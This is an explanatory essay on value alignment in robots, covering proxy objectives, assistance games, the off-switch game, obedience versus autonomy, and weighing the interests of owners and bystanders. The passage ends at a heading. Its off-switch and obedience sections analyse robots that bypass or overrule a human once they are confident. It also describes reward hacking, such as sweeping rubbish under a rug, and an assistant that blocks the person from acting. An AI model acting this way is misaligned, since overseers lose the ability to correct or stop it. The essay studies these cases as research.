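# Value alignment in robots when human interests and machine objectives conflict

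## What alignment means for a robot, and whose interests can conflict

Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act in line with what people want or value. In robotics, it concerns embodied AI, meaning AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a body such as an arm, a wheeled base or a humanoid. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes absent. Some papers treat alignment as coordinating objective functions, while others name a broad goal and give little direction for reaching it. McKinlay and colleagues define alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents that includes balancing conflicting demands that arise from different groups' values. This balancing is hard to leave out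 for robots because they often work in rooms that several people share, some of whom had no say in the robot being there.

A robot acts on a machine objective, which is the goal, score or trained tendency that actually determines what it does. The term does not imply that the robot has interests of its own. That objective can differ from what the owner wants. The owner's wishes can also differ from those of other people in the room, and matching the robot perfectly to its owner does not resolve that conflict.

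### How an order becomes a movement

Google DeepMind's robot system of July 2026 combines two models (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, observes the room, plans the steps and tracks progress. A vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, carries out the steps. When someone tells the humanoid Apollo 2 to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf, it walks to the table, picks up the can and takes it to the shelves. Developers can register the VLA as a tool, which the planning model then calls just as it calls a web search (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

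Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a smaller VLA that takes in text, images and readings of the robot's own posture, and outputs numbers that specify actions. The company recommends adding low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force, plus safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. Hard limits, such as a cap on speed or on how tightly a gripper may squeeze, belong in these lower layers.

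For robots with separate planning and moving parts, Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the behaviour as a product of two probabilities, which in simplified symbols is:

$$P(a \mid o) = P_{\text{move}}(a \mid c, b, z) \times P_{\text{plan}}(z \mid C, w)$$

Here $a$ is a short run of future movements, $o$ is everything observed so far, $c$ is the current camera images, $C$ is all the images up to now, $b$ is the robot's posture and $w$ is the person's instruction. The planner turns the instruction into an intermediate step $z$, such as "pick up the mug". The instruction appears only in the planner's factor, so anything the planner leaves out of $z$ ("quietly", "mind the jigsaw") never reaches the part that moves the arm. Other designs, such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, use one network to turn images and instructions into movements. This removes the handover, but also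 the intermediate step that a person could have read.

People's wishes, and proxies for them, enter this stack at several points, most obviously through the instruction but also through the training data. Much of that data is recorded demonstrations, so the robot picks up the habits of whoever recorded them. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) warn that a poor collection process can lead those people to maximise the volume of data instead of its quality.

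A reward function can be added afterwards. It is a formula that scores states or actions, and the robot is trained to make the score as large as possible. Kadam and Parsa describe a method called RECAP, which combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert interventions, and gives the model a measure of how much better than expected each action turned out. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) applied RECAP to espresso making, box assembly and the folding of eleven kinds of laundry. On the hardest task, the method more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. Throughput is a natural thing for a firm to measure, and it is a typical proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want.

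The company's settings also shape the machine objective. The American firm 1X sells a home humanoid named NEO, and according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report on the robot, cooking will be blocked entirely for the first owners. The terms in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbid safety-critical uses of the planning model in settings such as healthcare and transportation. The machine objective results from all of these together, and the owner contributes little more than the sentence spoken in the kitchen and a few choices in an app.

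### Six things an owner's order could mean

A home robot's maker might score it on items cleared per hour. The owner wants it to record video of the flat as it works. Her housemate, who did not buy the robot and gives it no orders, does not want to be filmed. The owner tells the robot to "clear the kitchen table", which holds dirty plates, a half-finished jigsaw, an unopened letter from her clinic, her tablets and a folder of the housemate's bank statements.

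If the robot is aligned with her instruction, it takes everything, including the jigsaw. If it is aligned with her intention, it takes the plates and leaves the jigsaw. If it is aligned with her revealed preferences, the ones her behaviour shows, it also throws away the letter from the clinic, because she threw away the last four unopened. Her informed preferences are what she would want if she knew the facts and reasoned well. The letter moves an appointment to tomorrow, and she would have kept it had she known that.

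Her interests are what is good for her, whether or not she wants it. Suppose she knows exactly what the tablets do and still wants them out of sight. Leaving them next to the kettle might be better for her health. Values, finally, are what an individual or a society judges that the robot morally ought to do. They also take the housemate into account, since she has no right to throw away the housemate's bank statements.

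Each of the six targets has problems. It is easy to check whether a robot followed an instruction, but following it too literally can miss what the person meant. An intention can be misinformed or malicious. Behaviour is ambiguous evidence because many different reward functions fit the same conduct, and choosing among them requires contested assumptions about how rational the person is. It also provides the least evidence about emergencies, which a robot rarely observes. Full information doesn't remove malice, since a perfectly informed owner can still want to spy on her housemate. Her interests do not determine what she is entitled to, since stealing might be in her interest. Aligning a robot with values requires deciding whose values to use, and because reasonable people disagree, part of the problem is finding a fair way to choose. The advantage of values is that they can include the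 other targets. A robot could follow its owner's direction within limits that protect everyone else, as in Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

Using a reward function also affects which interests the robot serves. A reward function suits quantities that can be added up and maximised, such as items per hour. The housemate's claim not to be filmed is different, because no number of clean tables is supposed to outweigh it. An engineer can subtract points for filming him, but a high enough item count would still outweigh the penalty.

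### The parties and three kinds of conflict

A principal is a person on whose behalf the robot should act. The owner is a principal, and so is a user who gives orders without owning the robot, such as a visiting parent. In a warehouse, the employer is a principal, while a worker nearby may be a user or only a bystander, someone the robot affects but who neither owns nor instructs it. The housemate is also a bystander, even though the robot operates in his home. The manufacturer is usually not present, but it chose the robot's training and settings and may want something in return.

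The owner's interests may first conflict with the machine objective itself. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) reports the AI researcher Stuart Russell's comparison with the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. In Conn's household example, a robot must cook a high-protein dinner in a house with no meat, and the cat disappears. A January 2017 post on the politics blog Duck of Minerva quotes Russell's explanation. If an objective depends on only $k$ of the $n$ variables that describe a situation, a system that optimises it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and some of those may be things people care about. In the kitchen, the score depends on items and minutes, but not on chipped plates or noise. A half-finished jigsaw would be worth a few hundred easy points because each piece counts as an item.

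Something also has to do the counting. Hansen and Xu report that their planning model, shown frames from a video of a task, picks the correct one of five progress bands 57.4% of the time and finds the moment when a key event occurs 91.3% of the time. If the maker's score relies on judgements like these, training can reward the robot for whatever the model classifies as cleared, even when it isn't. Sinha and colleagues mention a cleaning robot that sweeps the rubbish under the rug, which would score well on such a measure. As a remedy, Russell proposes leaving the robot uncertain about the goal and having it learn from people, which is the idea behind assistance games.

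Learning the owner's goal does not by itself protect anyone else. A post on Duck of Minerva describes a hypothetical AI assistant that fetches its user's medicine from the pharmacy. The quickest way might be to ignore traffic laws, skip the queue and not pay. According to the post, people in the AI community, when pressed, typically explain "value-aligned" as aligned with the user's values, which leaves the public out. A reader replied that most people's preferences already include the well-being of others, so a robot with a good model of its user would wait its turn. That seems right about the queue, since few customers want their robot to push in. But the argument fails when an owner has considered how an action would affect someone else and still wants the robot to do it.

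The housemate is in that position, and here one affected person's claim conflicts with another's. With 1X's NEO, which costs $20,000 or $499 a month, the owner controls remote access. If the robot doesn't know a chore, the owner can schedule and admit a 1X employee to guide it remotely. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* explains that the employee sees and hears through the robot. SMARTmania adds that the owner can also steer NEO through a headset from anywhere in the world.

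1X has its own interest in the pictures. Ynetnews' *NEO* quotes the company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, as saying that it cannot improve the product without customers' data, although SMARTmania reports that sharing is optional. 1X promises no-go zones and blurred faces to protect privacy. Ynetnews describes the zones as rooms the robot may not enter under remote control, while The Robot Report describes them as rooms it will never enter. The blurring would apply to anyone who does not wish to appear, which gives the housemate some protection, but it would not hide the letters on the table. These are the company's promises as reported by journalists, and most of the controls are in the owner's app.

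### Faults in the plan, in the movement and between them

In September 2026, Sinha and other roboticists divided the risks of general-purpose robots into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors (people who misuse or attack the robot). They define misalignment as behaviour that violates the values of the people concerned or of society even though the user intends no harm. It can originate in different parts of the robot.

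A robot's reasoning can be misaligned before it moves, as when it works out how to turn off a building's power outside scheduled maintenance. Its action can also be misaligned even if its plan is fine, as when it sets out to pick up a bag of chips but grips it so hard that it crushes the contents. The third possibility is that its reasoning and action disagree. The robot may produce a sensible plan and then act against it, or do the right thing for the wrong reasons.

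The examples are hypothetical, since Sinha and colleagues deliberately discuss notional robots. The distinction is still useful because each fault calls for a different check. A supervisor who reads the plan can catch the power cut in time, but reading the plan doesn't help with the chips, and it is much less useful in general if the robot's actions don't match its plans. Right conduct for the wrong reason is probably the hardest fault to detect. A robot might leave the housemate's bank statements alone only because the folder is too heavy for its gripper, and it would pass every test until he moved them to a lighter folder.

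Contextual hazards range from physical to semantic. Physical safety means that $x_t$, the state of the robot and its surroundings at time $t$, is never in $U$, the set of unsafe states. Engineers have decades of methods for keeping robots from colliding, falling or pressing too hard. Semantic safety means avoiding harms that depend on what objects and situations mean, such as serving peanuts to someone allergic, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old or leaving a blanket on a space heater. Serving peanuts involves the same positions and forces whether or not the guest is allergic.

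Sinha and colleagues place physical and semantic safety at opposite ends of a spectrum. Toward the semantic end, judging what is safe depends more on context, and the harm arrives later. They consider a complete list of semantic rules infeasible. Google DeepMind therefore assigns semantic safety to the reasoning model and leaves collisions and force to the layers below. A robot that films a housemate breaks no limit on force or speed, so only the upper layers or a company setting could stop it.

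### What a body changes

A robot's mistake can break an object or injure a person, whereas a user can ignore a bad sentence on a screen. Correcting the robot afterwards improves its next attempt but does not undo the harm. The people harmed may also not have agreed to any terms. An owner accepts terms of use, but her visitors, her children and strangers on the pavement do not. Sinha and colleagues cite a 2020 case in which a Roomba robot vacuum recorded a woman on the toilet.

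Software engineers often fall back on stopping the program, and robot makers do something similar. Parada reports that the new planning model can bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close, and Hansen and Xu report that it halted a humanoid near a person and resumed once the area was clear. Stopping is a good default for a robot carrying laundry, but a bad one for a robot halfway through lifting a person out of bed or holding a pan of hot oil when a child runs in. A humanoid that cuts power to its motors falls over. In such cases the safe course is to finish the movement or put the load down somewhere, and finding that course requires the same understanding of the situation as semantic safety.

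Current products mostly avoid these cases. Google DeepMind excludes healthcare, and NEO ships with cooking blocked. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* judged machines of this kind still far from ready for the home. But even in an ordinary kitchen, a robot that halts while the housemate makes his tea clears fewer items per hour. A maker who trains on that number will favour robots that stop later and less often, unless a hard limit prevents it.

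## Mathematical models of one person and one robot

Stuart Russell remarked that an optimiser pushes variables omitted from its objective to extremes, without specifying when this happens or how bad it gets. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) answered both questions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* for a simplified world with one principal and one robot.

### When a proxy drives out what it omits

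In their model, a state of the world has $L$ attributes, and the principal wants more of each. The robot's proxy objective depends on only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. Resources are limited, so past a certain point, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

The first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles at some state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts, and score higher, so it would not have settled yet.

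An omitted attribute's floor, the lowest level it can reach, may be tolerable, since a robot vacuum can only be so loud. The second theorem requires two conditions for the loss to be severe. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, under some technical assumptions, when each attribute brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. For any level of utility, there is then a floor low enough that full optimisation brings the principal down to that level or below. This is true of every incomplete proxy that rises with the attributes it counts, whatever the optimisation method. For a robot with a body, the second condition matters most, because the floor for a person's safety is very low.

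Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The proxy contains only the first two. If the proxy is their sum, maximizing it sets each of them to about 7.1 and the others to zero, for a total utility of 14.1, whereas an even split among all four would give 20. In their simulation, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting level. The same happened for every other pair of attributes. The early rise is a practical problem because a short trial of such a robot would look like a success.

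A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding a step on the way to the goal. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the goal pays a large reward but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. If the proxy gives even a small reward for an intermediate step, the agent earns a higher average reward by staying at that step forever. For the same reason, a robot that gets a small bonus for each plate it lifts might keep lifting plates.

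Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The robot could keep every omitted attribute unchanged, in which case any gain on a suitably weighted proxy is a real gain. But this requires it to hold constant a long list of things that nobody wrote down. Alternatively, the principal could update the proxy regularly. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot might destroy much of something she values for a tiny gain in score, so her only safe option is to switch it off at once. But if the robot wastes no resources, she can keep redirecting it to the attributes she currently cares about most, and each step will leave her better off. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with her reactions and does not hinder her from changing its objective.

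### A shared goal that only the person knows

An assistance game drops the fixed proxy. It models a human and a robot who share one goal that only the human knows, so the robot must infer it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to two earlier papers, from 2014 and 2016, the second of which named it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In each round $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, the human takes an action $a^H_t$ and the robot takes an action $a^R_t$. A parameter $\theta$ encodes what the human wants. She observes it and the robot does not, although the robot starts with probabilities over its possible values. Both try to maximise the same quantity:

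$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the shared reward, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The robot's reward depends on $\theta$, so the robot gains by learning what the person wants. It gains nothing from merely looking helpful, because her approval is not in the formula. Any conflict between them must come from the robot's ignorance, her mistakes, or misspecification, which means that the robot's model of people or their values is wrong.

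### The off-switch game

The smallest interesting assistance game has one decision. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues give the robot three options. It can act immediately and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the robot is deciding whether to throw away a pile of papers. With probability 0.6, throwing them away is worth +10 to the owner, and with probability 0.4 it is worth −20. Acting at once yields $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ on average, and switching off yields 0. An owner who never makes mistakes would allow the action exactly when it is good, so deferring to her yields $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ on average.

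If she gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whatever the correct answer is, deferring yields $6(1-e) - 8e = 6 - 14e$. This is still better than switching off unless she errs more than 43% of the time. A more confident robot has less to gain from asking her. At probability 0.95, acting yields 8.5 and deferring yields $9.5 - 10.5e$, so acting is better once $e$ exceeds about 0.095.

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer, error rate $e$ | Deferring is best while |
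|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | $6 - 14e$ | $e < 0.43$ |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | $9.5 - 10.5e$ | $e < 0.095$ |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | $9.9 - 10.1e$ | $e < 0.020$ |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version of this result. If the human is perfectly rational, deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot considers both a good and a bad outcome possible, because the robot learns from her decision whether the action is good. If the robot is already certain of the action's value, deferring is optimal only if she is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a matching result in a different model, where a robot facing a person of limited rationality also leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

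Real people err more often when little is at stake. The standard way to represent this is a noisily rational person, who chooses better actions more often, but not always. In the off-switch game, she allows an action worth $U$ with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where the $e$ in the formula is the mathematical constant and $\beta$ measures how noisy she is. With $\beta = 5$ she wrongly stops the good action 12% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one less than 2% of the time. A robot that is 60% sure then gets 5.1 from deferring, far more than from either alternative. A robot that is 95% sure gets about 8.35, slightly less than the 8.5 from acting, and so it would bypass her.

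If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its incentive to defer is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

The term $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply the chance of her approval rises as the action gets better, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is therefore more valuable when the robot is unsure and her decisions reflect what is good for her. The subtracted term is the value that would be lost if she overruled the robot at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so putting an off switch within the toddler's reach would be a mistake.

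Inflating $\sigma^2$, which seems from the formula to be an easy fix for designers, reduces the value a robot creates for its owner by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In the researchers' calculations, this loss grew with the number of actions open to the robot. They recommend representing uncertainty accurately instead.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) relaxes several of the original assumptions by allowing arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The original result also holds only if asking does not burden the human. In the example at 0.95, asking even an owner who never makes mistakes adds only 1 to the value of acting, so the robot would not ask if it put the harm of interrupting her above 1.

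The direction of her errors also matters. If she is reluctant to switch robots off and errs only by allowing bad actions, deferring at 0.95 yields $9.5 - e$. This is never less than the 8.5 from acting, so the robot has no reason to bypass her, but the switch gives her very little protection.

### Obedience and the advantage of autonomy

A person working with a robot usually gives it a series of orders, and the robot can learn from each of them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked when a robot should follow such orders. In their model, the value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as how quickly it clears the table and how much noise it makes. The person knows the weights $\theta$, but the robot does not. In each round, the person orders an action, and the robot decides whether to carry it out or do something else.

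Her orders are noisily rational, meaning she orders action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\beta}$, where $Q(a)$ is its value to her. If three actions are worth 3, 2 and 0 and $\beta = 2$, she orders the best one 55% of the time, the second 33% and the worst 12%. As $\beta$ approaches zero she becomes perfectly rational, and when $\beta$ is very large she orders each action about equally often.

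Obedience is the probability that the robot follows an order. The autonomy advantage is the average extra reward the robot earns compared with always following orders. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so any robot that does better must sometimes disobey.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model does at least as well on average as an obedient one if it updates its beliefs after each order and then takes the action with the highest expected value. It can always choose the ordered action, and it departs from the order only when everything it has learned, including the order itself, makes another action look better. The two robots behave identically only if the owner is perfectly rational. Over time, the robot that updates its beliefs comes to follow only the orders that are best for her. The noisier her orders are, the more it eventually gains by departing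 from them, but the more slowly it learns, because noisy orders are weak evidence.

In the simulations, each round offered ten actions with ten features, the noise level was $\beta = 2$, and the computer drew the owner's weights and the features from a standard normal distribution. The robot used maximum likelihood to estimate the owner's weights, choosing those that made the orders so far most probable. The robot's advantage rose towards the theoretical maximum while its obedience declined.

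Milli and colleagues then gave the robot a wrong list of features. When the list included extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the true list, and its advantage over a blindly obedient robot still reached the maximum. When features were missing, it obeyed less than it should have, and the advantage could turn negative, meaning its owner would have been better off with the blindly obedient robot. Suppose the kitchen robot's model records whether an object is dirty and how far it is from the sink, but not who owns it. If the robot's owner tells it to leave the housemate's folder alone, nothing in the model explains the order, so the robot would tend to treat it as noise and might clear the folder anyway.

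A wrong estimate of how noisy the owner is did less damage. It can change what the theoretically optimal robot does, but not what the maximum likelihood robot does, because a different $\beta$ rescales all the estimated weights equally and so leaves the ranking of actions the same.

The maximum likelihood robot can also check whether it is missing features. After a single order, it should agree with that order almost every time, provided some set of weights could make the order the best choice. The robot can therefore obey for the first few rounds and check whether its model, fitted to each order alone, would have chosen the same action. If the model often disagrees, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. A robot that ran this check on its first ten orders did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

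The check is sensible and takes little effort, but it works only if the missing feature affects early orders. Ten orders about dirty plates would not reveal a missing feature that matters only for folders. Both the check and the simulations also assume a noisily rational owner, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not truly like that. They recommend aiming for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, and making sure in the meantime that robots err on the side of obedience.

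### A ceiling on what one action can reveal

A rational human and a robot with the right list of goals can still fail if the robot misreads why the human acts. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac demonstrate this with four toy blocks in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026). One block already stands on another, and the human and then the robot will each add one more. The human wants one of two shapes. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

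The usual method for inferring goals, inverse reinforcement learning, treats the person as if she were working alone. Someone working alone on the wide shape must place her block at the side. Someone working alone on the tall shape could start with either placement, so she puts the block at the side half the time. Let $b$ be the probability that the robot initially gives to the wide shape. When it sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

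$$P(\text{wide} \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This is the highest probability the robot can reach, because the calculation already assumes that she never makes a mistake. The robot will help with the wide shape only if the result is above one half, which requires $b > 1/3$. If $b$ is below 1/3, a person who wants the wide shape cannot correct the robot in time. Starting from $b = 0.25$, a block at the side raises the probability only to 0.4, and the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her own block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, and the result is the same. The robot is not corrigible, meaning open to correction, in this round, even though it shares her goal and updates its beliefs correctly given its model of her.

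Their remedy is to have the robot interpret her action as if she knew that a simpler robot, of the kind just described, was watching and would sometimes make mistakes. The following figures, calculated from their reward table, assume $b = 0.25$ and a moderately noisy simpler robot. If she wants the tall shape, placing her block on top gives an expected reward of about 1.8, because the robot's remaining move is then fairly obvious. Placing it at the side gives only 1.2, because it leaves the robot in doubt. If she wants the wide shape, the side gives 0.8 and the top −0.2. The best first move now depends on her goal, so the improved robot treats a block at the side as a sure sign of the wide shape, and the ceiling disappears whatever the robot believed beforehand.

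Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible joint behaviour in what they call action-separable games. In these games, every goal has at least one signalling action that no other goal shares, and the person loses nothing by using it. Their algorithm checks whether a game qualifies, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of goals and actions. Many household tasks would probably fail the check. For example, an owner who carries one plate to the sink might want all the plates cleared, the whole table cleared or just that plate washed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games where one action fits several goals to future work.

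The proof also assumes that the person is close to perfectly rational and reasons in the way the robot expects. The researchers tested the method by calculation on the block example, without human participants. They acknowledge other researchers' concern that such robots may be sensitive to whether people really intend their actions as signals. They reply that the robot responds more strongly to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate, and so gives them more control.

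The reply is only partly convincing. Suppose one in four users wants the wide shape, the robot knows this, and nobody has heard of the signal. The simpler robot always builds the tall shape and satisfies 75% of users. The improved robot satisfies everyone who wants the wide shape, but it builds the wrong shape for the half of the others who happen to start at the side, so it satisfies only 62.5% overall. It satisfies more users than the simpler robot once more than a third of those who want the tall shape have learned to start on top. An owner who uses the robot every day could learn that quickly, but a visitor probably would not.

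### When the robot becomes confident or knows more

The table for the off-switch game contains an obvious objection to the whole approach. If a robot defers because it is uncertain, it will eventually stop deferring as it keeps learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the incentive to defer shrinks to zero as the variance does, and in Milli and colleagues' simulations, obedience fell as the robot learned.

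Defenders can answer that a robot which has learned correctly overrules its owner only when she is making a mistake, so she is better off on average. Even a robot that knows her preferences exactly has a further reason to ask her, because she may know something about the situation that it does not. This answer is sound if the robot's model is correct, but a robot whose model is missing a feature can become just as confident, and its owner then loses the chance to correct it when she needs to. The robot also has to estimate how often she errs. If it is 95% sure of an action and believes that she errs 12% of the time, it expects a payoff of 8.24 from deferring, which is less than it expects from acting, so it acts. If her true error rate is 2%, deferring would have yielded 9.29. These risks seem a good reason to build the switch so that it works whatever the robot has inferred.

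A robot may also know things that its owner does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that this can undermine the robot's deference to the human even when the two share a goal and the human is perfectly rational. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code works with. All four combinations are equally likely.

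| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an average payoff of $(-1 + 5)/4 = 1$. If the assistant runs the old-system code without asking and asks only about the other kind, the average is $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4$. The best policy for both of them is therefore for the assistant to sometimes act without asking. This works partly because the user can then tell from being asked which kind of code it is.

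If the human sees everything the robot sees, the robot can always defer to her at no loss, and if the robot sees everything she sees, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. Garber and colleagues construct a variant with three system versions in which the user at first sees only the first digit of the version number. Letting her see the whole number raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant then asks her less often. Adding one more message that the assistant can send her can also make it ask less often.

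If the robot can report everything it has observed, it once again loses nothing by deferring. Making robots report fully is realistic for a single yes-or-no fact about some code, but much less so for hours of video from a home. Where full reports are impossible, a designer can still require the robot to ask and accept the lower payoff. In the file example this means giving up 0.75, and a loss like that may well be worth accepting when an action could injure someone.

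*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic difficulty. Assistance games represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but they assume that she has one. If some of her values cannot be weighed against each other, there is no true $\theta$ for the robot to find. This may be less of a problem for the off-switch game than for the other models, because she only has to say yes or no to one proposed action. Learning feature weights from a long series of orders relies much more heavily on the assumption.

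### Larger games and better models of people

A common reason for dismissing assistance games was that nobody could solve any but very small ones, because the robot must plan over everything it might come to believe. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in a version of the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. There are over 20,000 possible actions and more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. Correctly placing or removing a block earns one point, and doing so incorrectly loses one.

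A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the assistant's placements early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers' own method, AssistanceZero, splits the work between a neural network, which predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search procedure, which uses those predictions to plan. With a simulated person, this assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%.

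Sixteen people then each built a house alone and with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating assistant 1.7 and an expert human helper 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero could learn from the correction and remove other misplaced blocks itself.

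The study also tested the assumption, behind most of the mathematics above, that people are rational or noisily rational. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight models of human players. The models that made this assumption predicted real players' actions poorly and built houses much faster than real players did, and assistants trained with them performed worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined recordings of real players with some planning. Those recordings covered only 18 sessions with five people, so building a better model than noisy rationality need not take much data, at least for a narrow task.

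*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient procedures by which a human and an assistant can both learn near-optimal behaviour through repeated interaction. In each round, the human sees her private state and acts, and the assistant then responds to her action.

These results counter the claim that assistance games cannot be scaled up, but they come from favourable conditions. In Minecraft, the true goal is a grid that a computer can score exactly, misplaced blocks can be removed, and mistakes hurt nobody. One design choice also shows how easily the assistant's goal can diverge from the person's. To help the standard method learn, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant may gain by preventing the person from acting so that it can take the actions itself.

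### From theorems to real robots

A theorem is most useful for refuting a general claim, because one counterexample is enough. The file-deletion game shows that a robot may not accept being switched off, even if it shares its owner's goal and the owner is rational. The block example shows that a robot cannot always be corrected in time, even if it updates its beliefs correctly. Both results hold no matter how good robots become at seeing or gripping objects.

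Positive guarantees are weaker evidence, since they hold only where their assumptions do. Some assumptions can be measured. For example, a manufacturer could record how often owners wrongly approve or refuse a proposed action and compare that rate with the thresholds in the off-switch game. It is harder to measure whether a robot's list of features is complete, because nobody can count the things its model leaves out. The theorems also describe the best policy for a given game. A vision-language-action model need not explicitly assign probabilities to possible goals, so a proof about such probabilities may not describe what it does.

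The basic game sets the value of switching off to zero, which is reasonable for a robot standing by a table but not for one halfway through lifting someone out of bed. Garber and colleagues' version allows this value to vary with the situation, but someone still has to specify it, since it can't be derived from a theorem.

The models also leave out the housemate. If filming him is worth +10 to the owner, a robot that defers to her perfectly will ask her permission, get it and start recording. Representing his claim would require a game with several principals, or at least a limit that the owner's approval cannot lift.

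## Mathematical models of several people with different interests

The owner in the earlier example wants her robot to film the flat as it works, and a robot that has learned only her goal ignores what this costs everyone else. The robot could record everywhere, only at the front door, or nowhere. Suppose these options are worth the following to her, her housemate and a visitor:

| Recording | Owner | Housemate | Visitor | Sum | Lowest |
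|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | −6 |
| At the door only | 6 | 1 | −1 | 6 | −1 |
| Nowhere | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

A robot that maximises only the owner's payoff records everywhere. One that maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs records only at the door, and one that maximises the payoff of whoever is worst off records nowhere. All three have exact information about everyone's payoffs, so better learning would not lead them to choose the same action.

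### Who counts, and for how much

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, state the general problem for an assistant with several principals. In simplified symbols, it looks for the action $a$ that achieves

$$\max_{a \in F} \; \sum_i w_i\, U_i(a)$$

Here $U_i(a)$ is person $i$'s payoff, $w_i$ is that person's weight, and $F$ is the set of permitted actions. Someone has to decide whom to include, how much weight to give each person and which actions to permit, and the robot has to learn the payoffs. Yang and colleagues take the weights and limits as given, and test only whether language models comply with them.

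In the flat, small changes to these choices alter the result. If the owner has a weight of 1 and the other two people have a weight of $\alpha$ each, recording everywhere scores $8 - 10\alpha$, recording at the door scores 6, and not recording scores $5\alpha$. The robot records everywhere if $\alpha$ is below 0.2, at the door if it is between 0.2 and 1.2, and nowhere if it is above 1.2. Adding a person to the list can also change the result. If a second visitor arrives with the same payoffs as the first, the score for recording at the door drops to 5 and the score for not recording rises to 7, so a robot that weighs everyone equally stops recording.

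### Why people would misreport

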